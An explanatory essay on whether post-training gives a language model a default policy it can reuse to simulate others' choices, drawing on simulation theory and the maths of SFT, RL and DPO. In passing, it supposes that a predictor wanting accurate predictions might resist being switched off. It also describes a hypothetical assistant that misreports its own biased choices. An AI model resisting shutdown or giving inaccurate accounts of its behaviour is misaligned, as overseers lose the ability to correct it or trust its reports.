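# Does reinforcement learning give a language model its own decision procedure to simulate with?

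## What would it mean for a language model to have a decision procedure of its own?

Simulation theory, from the philosophy of mind, is an account of how people work out what others think and will do. According to the theory, someone predicts another person's choice by putting herself in that person's position, making the choice in imagination, and taking the result as her forecast. She doesn't need general knowledge of human psychology, but she does need a working capacity to make decisions, which she already has because she uses it to make her own choices.

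That requirement is hard to apply to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A model is first trained to predict text written by millions of people who choose differently from one another, and it is far from obvious that it has any way of choosing besides theirs. Developers then train it to play one role, a helpful assistant, often by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes replies and a reward signal makes the better ones more likely. This may give the model a decision procedure that it can use to simulate others, or it may only make one character more likely than the rest. Deciding between these possibilities requires knowing what "using one's own decision-making" means, which philosophers have argued over since the 1980s.

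### Making the choice in imagination

Philosophers call the general ability mindreading, or folk psychology. If Steve wants a banana and believes there are none at home but some at the local shop, someone who knows this can explain why he has just gone out and predict where he is heading. Psychologists often call the same ability "theory of mind". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theory of Mind* points out that using this name assumes one of the rival explanations of the ability.

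The modern form of simulation theory dates from 1986, when Robert Gordon published "Folk Psychology as Simulation" and Jane Heal published "Replication and Functionalism". Alvin Goldman took up the idea in 1989 and developed it most fully in his book *Simulating Minds* (2006). In one of Gordon's examples, chess players report that they picture the board from the other side, treat the opposing pieces as their own, and then decide what to do.

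Stich and Nichols (1992) opposed the theory, but their paper *Folk Psychology* describes its mechanism most clearly. They start with a picture of ordinary choice that they admit is oversimplified: a decision-making system takes a person's beliefs and desires as input and produces a decision, which goes on to the mechanisms that control action. To predict what someone else will do, she feeds the system the other person's beliefs and desires instead of her own ("pretend" inputs) and disconnects it from the action controls, so that she does not act on the decision. In Gordon's words, the decision "isn't actually executed but rather ends up as an anticipation" of what the other will do. Stich and Nichols called this running the system off-line. The prediction should be right as long as the two people's decision-making systems are similar and the pretend inputs are close to the real ones. People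 can also use this method to predict their own behavior in circumstances that have not arisen: to find out what I would do if there were a burglar in the basement, I supply the pretend belief that there is one and see what I decide.

Simulation theorists disagree about whether the simulator then needs introspection. In Goldman's account, the simulator produces the pretend state, identifies what kind of state it is by introspection, and then judges that the other person is in it. Gordon thinks the introspection is unnecessary. To settle whether Tom believes that the dog Fido enjoys television, the simulator takes on Tom's role and asks whether Fido enjoys television. If Gordon is right, a system that can't introspect could still simulate others.

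Philosophers also disagree about what makes a process a simulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (1997) gives the example of Frank, who wants a beer, believes that the Central Café sells it, and decides to go in. Someone who imagines having the same desire and belief arrives at an imagined decision to go in, which resembles Frank's decision. But resemblance is too weak a test, as Susan Hurley objected, because a reasoner who knew enough about how minds work could calculate the same result without engaging her own decision-making. Hurley therefore defined simulation by reuse. A person *uses* a mechanism when it performs its primary function, and *reuses* it when it does some other job, as when the visual system produces a mental image instead of a perception. The encyclopedia's working definition requires both resemblance and reuse of the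 same type of mechanism.

Heal resisted the requirement that simulation use the same mechanism as real decisions. She thought a definition of simulation should not rule out a mind with one mechanism for real decisions and another, working on exactly the same principles, for imagined ones. Gregory Currie and Ian Ravenscroft answered that one mechanism is more economical than two, and that imagined decisions plainly draw on a person's real beliefs, which is hard to explain if the two mechanisms are isolated from each other. For a language model, the stricter, same-mechanism definition is more informative, because a large network could easily learn a separate routine for describing what assistants choose, and that routine might give correct answers without using anything that produces the model's own choices.

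### Predicting from a theory

The rival view, theory-theory, is that people predict one another using a body of mostly unconscious knowledge about how minds work. This knowledge might include the law that, other things being equal, someone who wants a result and believes a certain action will bring it about will decide to take that action.

Goldman described the difference as one between process-driven and theory-driven prediction. For example, a predictor's friend wants sushi and believes she can get some by calling Yama Sushi. A theory-driven predictor applies the law just given and concludes that her friend will call. A process-driven predictor imagines having the same desire and belief, finds herself deciding to call, and expects her friend to do the same. Both predictions are correct, and the predictor may be unable to say which method she used.

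Daniel Dennett suspected that simulating another person always depends on theory. He argued in 1987 that someone who imagines being a suspension bridge in a strong wind can predict her own movements only as well as her knowledge of physics allows, and that imagining another person's beliefs should be no different. Heal and Goldman accepted this for the bridge, because a person is nothing like a bridge and has to rely on a theory of bridges. But they argued that a system simulating a relevantly similar system can run its own process and see where it ends up. Frank Jackson replied that the simulator must at least assume the similarity, which looks like a small piece of theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that the similarity has to hold, but the simulator doesn't have to believe in it. Salt likewise dissolves because of its molecular structure, and no knowledge of chemistry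 is needed for that to happen.

Whether a neural network predicts people by using a theory depends on how broadly "theory" is defined. Stich and Nichols used the word for any internally stored body of information about a domain, including information that sits in a network's connection strengths and that nobody could write out as rules. On this usage, everything a language model has learned about people from their writing is theory, and the absence of explicit laws does not support the simulation theorists. Jerry Fodor suggested that the decision-making system itself might work by applying a stored theory of decision, in which case a person who runs it off-line is both simulating and using a theory. Stich and Nichols conceded that the simulation theorists would have won if people did this, but they denied that people predict others with the system that makes their own decisions, whatever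 that system contains.

This is the version of the dispute that applies best to language models. Everything a model does depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, so it always draws on stored information. But we can still ask whether it forecasts a choice using the same information that produces the choice.

### What ignorance should do to a prediction

Stich and Nichols proposed a way to tell whether a person predicts other people's choices by simulation or from a theory. An engineer who tests a model aeroplane in a wind tunnel does not need to understand every quirk of its aerodynamics, because the model has the same quirks. An engineer who calculates from a textbook will repeat the textbook's errors. Similarly, a person who predicts by simulation should be right even about oddities of human choice that she has never heard of, while a person who predicts from a theory should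 err wherever the theory is false or incomplete. Stich and Nichols called a capacity *cognitively penetrable* if the subject's knowledge or ignorance of the domain affects her performance. Theory-driven prediction should be penetrable, unlike process-driven prediction such as simulation.

They then collected experimental results that people fail to predict. Shoppers who judged a row of identical garments strongly preferred the ones furthest to the right, and virtually all denied, when asked, that position had influenced them; people who only imagine the scene expect to choose at random. In another experiment, researchers persuaded subjects that they were good at telling real suicide notes from fakes, and the subjects went on believing it after learning that the evidence was bogus. The most discussed case was Ellen Langer's experiment, in which she sold one-dollar tickets for an office football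 pool and later offered to buy them back. People who had no choice of ticket asked for $1.96 on average, while people who had picked their own asked for $8.67. When Stich described the experiment to large undergraduate classes, almost no one predicted this result.

Paul Harris and Goldman replied that a simulation can go wrong either because the predictor's decision-making differs from the target's or because the predictor gives their own decision-making the wrong pretend inputs. Langer's subjects had each been in only one condition and had held their tickets for days, whereas the students heard about both conditions within a minute or two. It would not be surprising if the students failed to imagine the subjects' state of mind correctly.

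Stich and Nichols accepted the criticism and, with two co-authors, ran a better experiment, reported in *Varieties of Off-Line Simulation*. They first repeated Langer's study without the delay. Thirty subjects judged whether sentences were grammatical and got a lottery ticket in return. When later asked to name a price for the ticket, those who had been given no choice of ticket asked $1.60 on average, and those who had chosen asked $6.29. The researchers then filmed a confederate going through the procedure and showed 38 people a version with a choice and 39 a version without. These observers had to predict his price. Their predictions averaged $7.82 with a choice and $9.37 without, the reverse of the subjects' pattern, though the difference was not statistically significant. After the researchers dropped absurdly high answers (above $15), the averages were $4.62 and $3.47, again with no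 significant difference. The observers also predicted the confederate's judgments of grammaticality, and these predictions matched the experimenters' own judgments 84% of the time. This would be expected if people predict such judgments by consulting their own sense of what is grammatical, an explanation that Nichols and colleagues found quite plausible.

The experiment made the reply about inputs harder to defend, since the observers came from the same population as the subjects and watched the whole scene. But picking a ticket may affect a person in a way that watching someone else pick one does not, and that effect may be the input an observer lacks. Heal (1996), in *Simulation and Cognitive Penetrability*, attacked the test itself by denying that predictions made by simulation must be impenetrable. She observed that the errors were all instances of irrationality, and on her view simulation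 covers only the rational steps from one thought to another. Similarly, nobody can simulate the effects of a drug by imagining that they have taken it. In *Cognitive penetrability, rationality and restricted simulation* (1997), her two opponents called that restriction unprincipled. They granted that penetrability is not decisive evidence against simulation, but insisted that simulation theorists still had to explain the errors. In *Rethinking Co-cognition*, they restated what they had conceded to Heal, that penetrability is not useful for deciding between the accounts because what a person knows or believes can affect a simulation too.

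The test is still partly useful after this retreat. Bad inputs explain a wrong prediction as well as a bad theory does, but a theory-theorist would find it much harder to explain a correct prediction of a quirk that the predictor had no information about. It is difficult to make sure that the predictor had none. Langer's tickets would be worthless for testing a language model whose training text includes the psychology literature. The test would need a quirk that is peculiar to the model and absent from everything it had learned from.

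People also tend to assume that others know what they know and would choose as they would, an error that both simulation and theory can explain. Simulation theorists say that the predictor has failed to keep her own beliefs and desires out of the pretend inputs. The error could also come from a mistaken theory. Three-year-olds who have seen a chocolate bar move from a box to a cupboard expect Maxi, who was out of the room, to look in the cupboard. Stich and Nichols pointed out that these children may simply hold a crude theory that people believe whatever is true. Most philosophers now expect human mindreading to involve both simulation and theory, but nobody has established the proportions.

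### From predicting text to playing an assistant

Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Developers train it on an enormous amount of existing text, adjusting its weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. To generate text, a program draws a token according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats. A *base model* is one that has had only this training. If its input is the opening of a story in which a banker has to choose between two loans, it continues with something a banker in such a story might do, and if the story is about a gambler, it continues differently.

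*Post-training* is the later training that turns a base model into an assistant. In *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), developers take example replies of the kind they want and train the model to predict them, just as it learned to predict other text. In *direct preference optimization* (DPO), they take pairs of replies to the same request and make the one a judge preferred more likely relative to the other. In *reinforcement learning* (RL), the model writes its own replies, a scorer rates them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The scorer might be a second model that has learned which replies people like, or a program that checks whether a sum is right. Text that the model itself sampled is *on-policy*, and any other text is *off-policy*. Developers can do SFT and DPO entirely on off-policy text, but under RL the model learns from replies it wrote itself.

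The *assistant role* is the single speaker that all of this training teaches the model to play. This speaker answers the user helpfully and in a fairly consistent manner, whatever the subject.

In reinforcement learning, a *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. For a language model, the actions are tokens or whole replies. Every language model has a policy in this sense, including base models, because all any of them does is assign probabilities to the next token. So having a policy doesn't show whether a model has its own way of choosing. A language model's decision procedure is whatever in the model determines which option it outputs when the input presents a choice. This definition applies whether or not models have beliefs and desires like those in Stich and Nichols's picture.

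### A default policy, recognition and reuse

The question of whether a model has "its own decision procedure to simulate with" combines three separate conditions. The model might have a *default policy*, a way of choosing that belongs to it in its standard role and not equally to every character it can write. It might show *recognition* by distinguishing, in its outputs or reports, what it produced from what others produced. And it might *reuse* its default policy by running it on a hypothetical case to predict a choice.

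A model can have a default policy without reusing it to predict its own choices. Suppose an assistant model has to pick between pairs of equally qualified job applicants, and it picks the one listed first four times out of five. This preference appears however the user words the request, but disappears when the prompt asks for the verdict of an invented recruiter. That would be a default policy. Now a user asks, in a fresh conversation, whether the order of the names would affect the model's choice. The model answers that it would judge on merit alone, because that is how fair-minded assistants describe themselves in the text it learned from. Its prediction comes from a theory of how assistants behave, and that theory doesn't describe this model accurately. The shoppers who chose among garments were in much the same situation.

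Stich and Nichols pointed out that people can't use their decision-making system to predict anything unless they can also take it off-line, feed it pretend inputs and read its output as a forecast. They thought a child might acquire these abilities one at a time. A child who could supply pretend inputs but not yet take the output off-line might act out another person's part without being able to say what that person would do. In a language model, the difference between having a decision-making system and being able to predict with it is easy to overlook, because the model's choices and forecasts are both text. A model that reports "I would recommend the first applicant" has made a forecast rather than a choice, and it could have produced that sentence without running anything like the process it would use to choose.

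Recognition can also occur without reuse. A model that picks out its own summary from a set of four may be relying on a few phrases it favours. An ordinary text classifier with enough samples could do as well, though it has no policy for writing summaries. A model's reports about itself are even weaker evidence, since developers can train it to state its name and maker just as they train it to state any other fact. Reuse could also occur without recognition. If Gordon is right that simulation needs no introspection, a model could run its default policy on a hypothetical case without anything in it marking the policy as its own.

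Reuse does require a default policy, and here the distinction between use and reuse counts to some extent against base models. When a base model continues the banker's story, it may get the banker's choice right, but the mechanism it uses has predicting text as its primary function. The model has no ordinary decision-making that it could take off-line. People who hold the simulator view, that a language model can run many characters and is identical with none of them, would say that the banker's way of choosing is at work there and the model's is not. By Stich and Nichols's wide standard, what the model has learned about bankers would then count as a theory of bankers. A default policy would change the case, because the model would then have a mechanism whose primary function is making its own choices, and it could reuse that mechanism to simulate the banker's.

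## Does a model trained only to predict text have a policy of its own?

The training that produces a base model, called *pretraining*, adjusts the weights to reduce a single number, the *loss*. This is the average, over the whole training text, of the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next:

L = −(1/N) Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here xₜ is the token at position t and N is the number of tokens in the text. A token adds nothing to the sum if the model gave it a probability of 1. With natural logarithms, it adds 0.69 if the probability was 0.5 and 4.6 if it was 0.01.

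### What the loss rewards

Suppose the training text comes in equal amounts from two authors who often mention what they order in cafés. Author A orders tea 90% of the time and coffee otherwise. Author B orders tea 20% of the time. If nothing in the text so far indicates who is writing, the chance that the next word is "tea" is the average of the two, 55%. Predicting 55% also minimizes the average loss, at 0.69 per order. A model biased toward tea that put the probability at 90% would average 1.09, and training would correct it.

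But 55% isn't anyone's preference, because A strongly prefers tea and B strongly prefers coffee. A model doesn't need to favor either drink to predict both people well. Likewise, any leaning it has about loans, job applicants or politics raises the loss if it moves predictions away from what people actually wrote. The formula also doesn't include the writer's identity, so it counts the words of a banker, a gambler and a fictional robot in the same way and marks none of them as the model's own.

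During training, the model has no author to identify with and no influence on what it reads. If it gives "coffee" a probability of 99% but the author wrote "tea", it makes its next prediction from a text that contains "tea". It therefore can't learn from the effects of its outputs, the way a person who keeps ordering bad coffee can learn to order something else. *From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) describes a model at this stage as a passive observer, with no incentive to model the consequences of its outputs or to recognize its own generations.

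A predictor's outputs can affect later training text through a slower loop. *Why Simulator AIs Want to Be Active Inference AIs* gives the example of a model that finds a good way to explain a mathematical formula. People learn the explanation from their chats and repeat it in papers and blogs, and the next model trains on those. This reinforces whatever computation produced the explanation, without any reinforcement learning. But the outputs are a small part of a huge corpus, and the loss function is the same for them as for everyone else's writing. Training therefore pushes the next model to predict its predecessor well, along with all the other authors, but not to adopt the predecessor's choices as its own.

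### The simulator view

These two observations are the core of the simulator view, whose best-known statement is *Simulators* (2022), an essay by the pseudonymous researcher janus. It was published shortly before ChatGPT, when language models were less obviously conversational. Scott Alexander recalls in Astral Codex Ten's *Janus Simulators* that a model told to write a poem about trees would usually do it badly, because it treated the command as the beginning of a text to continue.

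In *Simulators*, janus distinguished the *policy*, the network that training produced, from the *effective agent*, whoever seems to be pursuing goals in the text. In a chess program that learned by reinforcement, these are the same thing. In a text predictor they are different, because the network will just as readily continue a story about an agent with the opposite goals, or end the scene and drop the agent. The essay compares the network to the laws of physics and the characters to the things that move according to them. The same physics governs a student who passes an exam and one who fails it, but we attribute mastery of the material, or the lack of it, to the student rather than to physics. The essay therefore calls the network the *simulator* and the characters its *simulacra*.

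The idea that the network itself wants to play roles or to predict text correctly is an additional hypothesis, and janus had seen no evidence for it. The essay argues that if it did, we should expect it to steer towards text that is easy to predict, or to resist being switched off, because an agent that wanted accurate predictions would have reasons to do both. Training gives the network no basis for such desires, because it never samples the model's output and evaluates what follows.

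This argument is about what training rewards, and a network might still learn something that training doesn't reward. The essay's claim covers only models that have really learned the prediction objective, and the essay lists as an open question whether actual models might end up with some other objective.

Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, tested the idea with a small artificial dataset. He imagined an encyclopedia with three kinds of author in equal numbers: some believe one set of propositions, some believe another, and some believe everything in both sets, contradictions included. Each article has a single author. Andreas generated 10,000 articles of ten propositions each and trained a small neural network to predict them, without author labels. Of the articles the trained network produced, 31% fitted the first kind of author, 33% fitted the second, and 36% could only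 have come from the third, roughly matching the equal mix in the training data. The network's internal state also encoded the type of author within each article. A linear classifier could identify the type 98% of the time from the state at the fifth token. When Andreas set the network's starting state to the average for the first type, 89% of its articles were of that type.

He concluded that the network as a whole is clearly not an agent, since the articles it writes don't even describe its toy world consistently with one another. It can be made to write like one of the authors, but it has no consistent view of that world until a context supplies one. The authors in this experiment only listed facts, so the result shows that training on prediction can produce a network like this, but not how closely real models resemble it.

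Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, illustrated the lack of commitment with the game of 20 questions. A user asks a chatbot to think of an object, then asks it yes-or-no questions. When she gives up, the chatbot names an object that fits its answers. If she regenerates that reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that fits them equally well, which could not happen if it had settled on one at the start. They think the model treats characters the same way, maintaining at any point a weighted mixture of all the characters consistent with the text so far. They add that a chatbot could easily avoid the problem by writing the object down where the user can't see it. So the game shows only that a model need not have made a choice when its text implies that it has.

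They conclude as firmly as janus that the simulator has no agency, beliefs or preferences, and that there is "no such thing as the true authentic voice of the base LLM". It is unclear how much of this is a finding and how much is a recommendation about how to talk. In a footnote to *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), Shanahan presents role play as a framing that lets people use anthropomorphic language with a degree of impunity. Someone can adopt the framing for that reason without showing that a particular network lacks preferences. The evidence for the claim itself comes from the training objective and from cases like the encyclopedia.

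### When the model reads its own output

So far the model has only made predictions about other people's text. When it generates text, it also has to read what it has just produced. Suppose the model from the café example gives tea its 55% and the program happens to draw "tea". The model now reads a text whose author ordered tea, and A is much more likely to have written that than B:

P(A | tea) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.82

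The probability of tea at the next order is therefore 0.82 × 0.9 + 0.18 × 0.2, or 77%. If the program had drawn "coffee" instead, the probability that A was writing would have dropped to 11%, and the probability of tea at the next order would have been 28%. After a few more orders, the text will almost always follow one author's habits. A random draw determines which author's, and about half of all runs would go the other way, but an observer who saw only the later part of one run might well conclude that the model had a firm preference for one drink.

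This is right for writing a story. A real document has one author with steady habits, and the sampled documents come out as if the program had picked an author at random and let that author write everything. This becomes an error when the authors' choices depended on information the model doesn't have. Suppose A and B have the same tastes, but the coffee machine in A's café is usually broken. The figures are unchanged. Now someone uses the model to place orders in an actual café. It samples "tea", and with that word in its input, the probability it assigns to being in A's café rises from 50% to 82%, although nobody has checked the machine and "tea" was a random draw.

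In *Shaking the foundations*, Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) analysed this error, which they call a self-delusion. In their simplest example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. An expert who has been told where the prize is always opens the right box. A model learns from records of the expert's choices and their results, but not of what the expert was told. It is faultless as a predictor, because the box the expert opens always contains the prize. When the model has to choose a box itself, it picks one at random and then predicts with certainty that it will find the prize, although the correct probability is one half.

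The remedy is to treat the model's own action as an *intervention*, written do(tea), instead of as an observation. An ordinary update multiplies the probability of each hypothesis by how likely that hypothesis made the action. An update on an intervention leaves this factor out, because the model chose the action itself and so the action carries no information about the hidden facts. The probability of A then stays at 50%, and the probability of the next tea stays at 55%. The model can still learn from its action's effects, such as the waiter's reply.

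Ortega and colleagues showed the difference in a simulated gambling game with five levers. The best lever pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert knows which lever is best and pulls it 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. Their model imitated this expert for twenty rounds without being told which lever was best. When the model counted its own pulls as evidence of which lever was best, it tended to repeat them, and in two of three runs it spent most of its pulls on a wrong lever. When it treated its pulls as interventions, it tried more levers early on and was mostly pulling the best one by the end of all three runs. Six runs are too few to be much of an experiment, but they illustrate a mathematical result that doesn't depend on them.

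*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) gives a hypothetical example of this error in a language model. Someone asks the model who wrote a research paper, and the model is unsure and guesses "Maxwell". It is then continuing a text that names Maxwell as the author. People who write such sentences usually know what they are talking about, so the model continues as if Maxwell were the author. Ortega and colleagues expect the effect to be small where the rest of the text reveals the hidden facts, and large where it is ambiguous.

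To avoid the delusion, a model has to recognize the tokens it sampled and treat them differently from the same tokens written by somebody else. Ortega and colleagues say that for practical purposes the two are best seen as entirely different symbols. People seem to have a similar mechanism. When the brain sends a command to the muscles, it also sends a copy to the sensory system, which may be why we can't tickle ourselves. Pretraining can't teach a model to make the distinction in this way, because it provides no tokens that the model has just sampled, and in fact G. and Lindsey found that a base model was almost as confident reading other models' text as its own.

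Douglas and colleagues describe a second problem, which concerns reuse. In their card game, a player chooses a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Three diamonds always win. Opening with a heart wins half the time, whatever the player chooses later, and every other sequence loses. A model learns from players who choose at random. Only a quarter of those who open with a diamond win, so two thirds of all winning games begin with a heart. If we ask the model to continue a winning game, it therefore opens with a heart two thirds of the time. But if it opened with a diamond, it would play two more diamonds and win, because every winning game that starts with a diamond continues that way.

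The model thus makes its first move as if a weaker player were going to take over. It has a good rule for the later rounds but doesn't use it to work out what would happen after a diamond. Instead, it relies on how players in the data usually behave, which makes its forecast theory-driven in Goldman's sense. Further training on its own winning games gradually solves the problem. In this game, each round of retraining doubles the odds of opening with a diamond, from 1:2 to 1:1, then 2:1 and so on. Douglas and colleagues proved that such retraining leads to optimal play in the limit, and they demonstrated both failures, and how retraining corrects them, in small models that play simple games. Large language models may or may not fail in the same way, but a base model has had no training that would prevent it.

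### Could a predictor have a policy anyway?

Every language model has a policy in the formal sense, including one trained only to predict text. Defenders of the simulator view don't deny this, and janus repeatedly calls the network a policy. Ortega and colleagues likewise call pretrained language models agents that generate actions. A model that predicts a grandmaster's moves can play chess.

But a default policy needs a standard role to belong to, and a base model has none. The model gives tea 55% only when the text has no clue about the author, and a clue changes this to 90% or 20%. A habit that appears in everything the model writes, such as a tendency to repeat phrases, would be a real fact about the network, but it wouldn't be a default policy because all the characters would share it. The objection has more force for a model trained on one person's writing. That model would choose in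 one consistent way, with no other characters for contrast, so the definition hardly helps us decide whether the way of choosing is the model's or the person's. General-purpose base models are very different from this. For them, the objection establishes a policy in the formal sense, but not one that meets any of the three conditions.

Some evidence also suggests that predicting text and acting for a user are different tasks. *Predicting vs. Acting* (2024) reports that models trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback predicted text consistently worse than their base models, and that further training on prediction did not fully close the gap. If the base model already made choices as the assistant does, it is hard to see why learning to be the assistant would have made it so much worse at predicting other people's text. The comparison can't rule out more mundane causes, though,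 such as general damage from the additional training.

A better objection is that one set of weights produces every character, so whatever works out the banker's decision is also available for the gambler's. There is evidence that characters do share parts of the network. Andreas describes a network trained on 82 million Amazon product reviews, in which a single unit tracked whether a review was favourable. The unit predicted the verdicts of film reviews with 92% accuracy, and researchers could make the network write praise or complaints by fixing the unit's value. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) report in *The Persona Selection Model* that in much larger models, the internal representations that characterize an assistant are also used for human and fictional characters.

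On the definition that Hurley and others favour, simulation requires this kind of common mechanism. Heal restricts simulation to rational steps of thought, which makes the objection stronger, because a base model may well take those steps in the same way for every character. For example, it could use the same computation to multiply 347 by 28, or to work out that a loan at 9% costs more than one at 6%, whether the character is a banker or a gambler.

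Even so, characters can share machinery without sharing a way of choosing. The unit in the review network represents praise and complaint equally well and favours neither. The model can use arithmetic to work out which loan is cheaper, but to predict whether a character would take it, the model needs the character's preferences, which it has to get from the text. People who simulate also feed in the other person's desires, but the system they use otherwise runs on their own desires. A base model has the shared mechanism that reuse requires, but nothing of its own to run it on when nobody supplies a character. I would count this as meeting half of the condition for reuse. It meets neither of the other conditions, because machinery that every character shares doesn't give the model a default policy or help it tell its own text from anyone else's.

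Finally, the training text already contains AI assistants, both real and invented. Shanahan and colleagues point out that a model can play the helpful assistant or the rogue AI of science fiction because its training set has plenty of examples of both. Marks and colleagues note that developers have long obtained a rudimentary assistant without post-training by giving a base model a dialogue to complete, in one case after fourteen sample conversations in which the assistant behaved helpfully. In any corpus gathered since ChatGPT's release, some of the assistant text will have come from actual language models, perhaps including earlier versions of the model being trained.

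Nothing in the loss leads a base model to treat these passages as being about itself. It learns how assistants talk in the same way it learns how bankers talk, and it needs a prompt to produce either. If it continues a dialogue by saying that it is an AI made by a certain company, it is predicting what such a speaker would say, not recognizing itself, and it would have named another company if the earlier lines had pointed to one. The assistant is also not a default policy while it remains one character among many, and without a default policy the model has nothing to reuse. The assistants in web text therefore meet none of the three conditions, although they do mean that post-training starts with a character the model can already play.

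## What does post-training change, and does it select a character or create a policy?

Post-training might only select the assistant from the many characters a base model can already write, or it might create a new policy. We can't tell which from the training objective alone, because SFT, RL and DPO can all bring the model from the café example to the same probability of ordering tea.

### The three objectives

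SFT keeps the loss from pretraining but usually applies it to only part of the text. *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023), a study of SFT on openly available data, gives the usual form:

L = −Σ mⱼ log p(tⱼ | t₁, …, tⱼ₋₁)

Here tⱼ is the token at position j, and mⱼ is 1 if the token belongs to the assistant's reply and 0 if it belongs to the user's message. The model still reads the user's words, but training no longer corrects its predictions of them. *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (2025) describes this mask as the convention but proposes giving the user's tokens some weight too. Unlike pretraining, training with the mask treats one speaker differently from all the others. Within the assistant's replies, though, the task is still prediction. If 90% of the example replies order tea, the loss is lowest when the model orders tea 90% of the time.

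RL raises the average of the reward r(x, y), where x is the prompt and y is the model's own reply. In the standard version, developers also subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, whose policy they call the reference policy, π_ref:

maximize E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

E is the average over the model's own replies. The KL divergence is the average of log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) over the same replies. It is zero when the two policies agree, and it grows as the new policy gives more probability to replies that were rare under the old one. β sets how much reward it takes to justify a given departure from the old policy.

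The best policy under this objective has an exact formula, which *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives in a few lines. For a fixed prompt, we want the probabilities π(y) that maximize

Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log(π(y) / π_ref(y))

and add up to 1. With a Lagrange multiplier λ for that constraint, setting the derivative with respect to each π(y) to zero gives

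r(y) − β (log(π(y) / π_ref(y)) + 1) + λ = 0

So log π(y) equals log π_ref(y) + r(y)/β, plus a constant that is the same for every reply. Taking exponentials gives

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each reply keeps its old probability, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward.

Suppose the scorer gives 1 for tea and 0 for coffee, and β is 0.5. The formula multiplies tea's 55% by e², or about 7.39, and leaves coffee's 45% unchanged. Tea's share becomes 4.06 / (4.06 + 0.45), which is 90%. The objective is then 0.75, compared with 0.55 if tea stays at 55%. Always ordering tea would give 0.70, because going from 90% to 100% increases the penalty more than the reward.

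Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, used the same formula to avoid RL altogether. They solved it for the reward, which gives r(x, y) = β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x). The last term is the same for any two replies to a prompt, so it cancels when we compare them. They also assumed that a judge prefers one reply to another with probability σ(difference in reward), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). If y₁ is the reply the judge preferred and y₂ the one the judge rejected, the DPO loss for that pair is

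L = −log σ( β log(π(y₁ | x) / π_ref(y₁ | x)) − β log(π(y₂ | x) / π_ref(y₂ | x)) )

This loss produces larger updates for pairs the model currently ranks in the wrong order. Judges who prefer tea in 73% of comparisons behave as if tea's reward were 1 higher than coffee's. With β at 0.5, DPO on their verdicts also has its optimum at a 90% probability of tea. If the judges always preferred tea, the loss would keep falling as that probability approached 100%.

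In the original DPO recipe, the starting model writes the pairs of preferred and rejected replies before training begins. Training on these pairs teaches the model more than to imitate the better reply. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of open models, further SFT on the preferred replies alone made the model worse on every evaluation, while DPO on the same data improved it.

### Why a single answer can't decide

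If author A orders tea 90% of the time, a model that answers "tea" at the same rate might have learned either to write as A or, equally possibly, to order tea in this role independently of A.

A's other habits could help show whether the model has settled on being A or has only learned to order tea. Suppose A uses British spelling, B uses American spelling, and the reward depends only on the drink. A model that had settled on being A would always write "colour", while one that had only learned to order tea would still write it half the time. The exact optimum is between the two. It multiplies the probability of every text in which the author orders tea by the same factor, whoever the author is, and 82% of those texts are A's. A's share of all texts rises from 50% to 75%, so "colour" appears 75% of the time. But if we mixed the two authors in those proportions, they would order tea only 72%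 of the time. The optimum therefore reweights texts, changing the authors' weights only as a side effect, and no mixture of the two authors can match it.

A stronger reward makes the mismatch obvious. With β at 0.1, the model orders tea more than 99.99% of the time, which neither author does, while A's share never goes above 82% however small β becomes. A real corpus has millions of writers, some of whom never drink coffee, so someone who believes that training selects characters can always say that it selected one of them. Their claim is testable only if they also predict which other habits the model will pick up along with ordering tea.

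The formula also doesn't cover prompts that don't occur in training, because it gives the best policy for each prompt separately and those prompts don't enter the objective. If all the rewarded prompts were about cafés, what the model orders on a train depends on how the network has stored the change, and selection and creation are competing hypotheses about this.

### Training as selection

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, pointed out that the optimum has the form of Bayes' rule. The starting model is the prior, exp(r/β) is the evidence, and π* is the posterior. They showed that maximizing the penalized reward amounts to bringing the model as close as possible to this posterior. RL then looks much like a predictor updating on new information about the text it is continuing.

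Without the penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring reply, even when the reward captures human preferences perfectly. Korbak and colleagues argued that this is the wrong goal for a language model, and that the method works because of the penalty. They noted that a related method gets comparable results by pulling the model toward a target distribution, though it isn't equivalent to RL. They concluded that RL may be a poor framework for this kind of training, and they preferred approaches that treat an agent as a generative model instead of a decision rule. This fits the simulator view well, since a base model would still be a predictor after RL, but with better information.

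The theorem is weaker support than it looks. It concerns texts, and the café example shows that a posterior over texts can differ from any mixture of authors. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026), which restates the result, calls exp(r/β) a "pseudo-likelihood". This factor needn't be the probability of any actual observation.

The theorem also applies only when training includes the penalty. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) used the result to support the idea that this kind of RL conditions a predictor, but conceded that in practice an explicit penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping training early, which the theorem doesn't cover. Many developers have since dropped the penalty when training models to reason. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of such projects, lists DAPO, Dr. GRPO and MiMo among those that omit it and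 still get strong results, while Light-R1 and Logic-RL keep it. The developers of another model, Skywork-OR1, found that the penalty held the model so close to its starting point that its scores on a mathematics test stopped improving.

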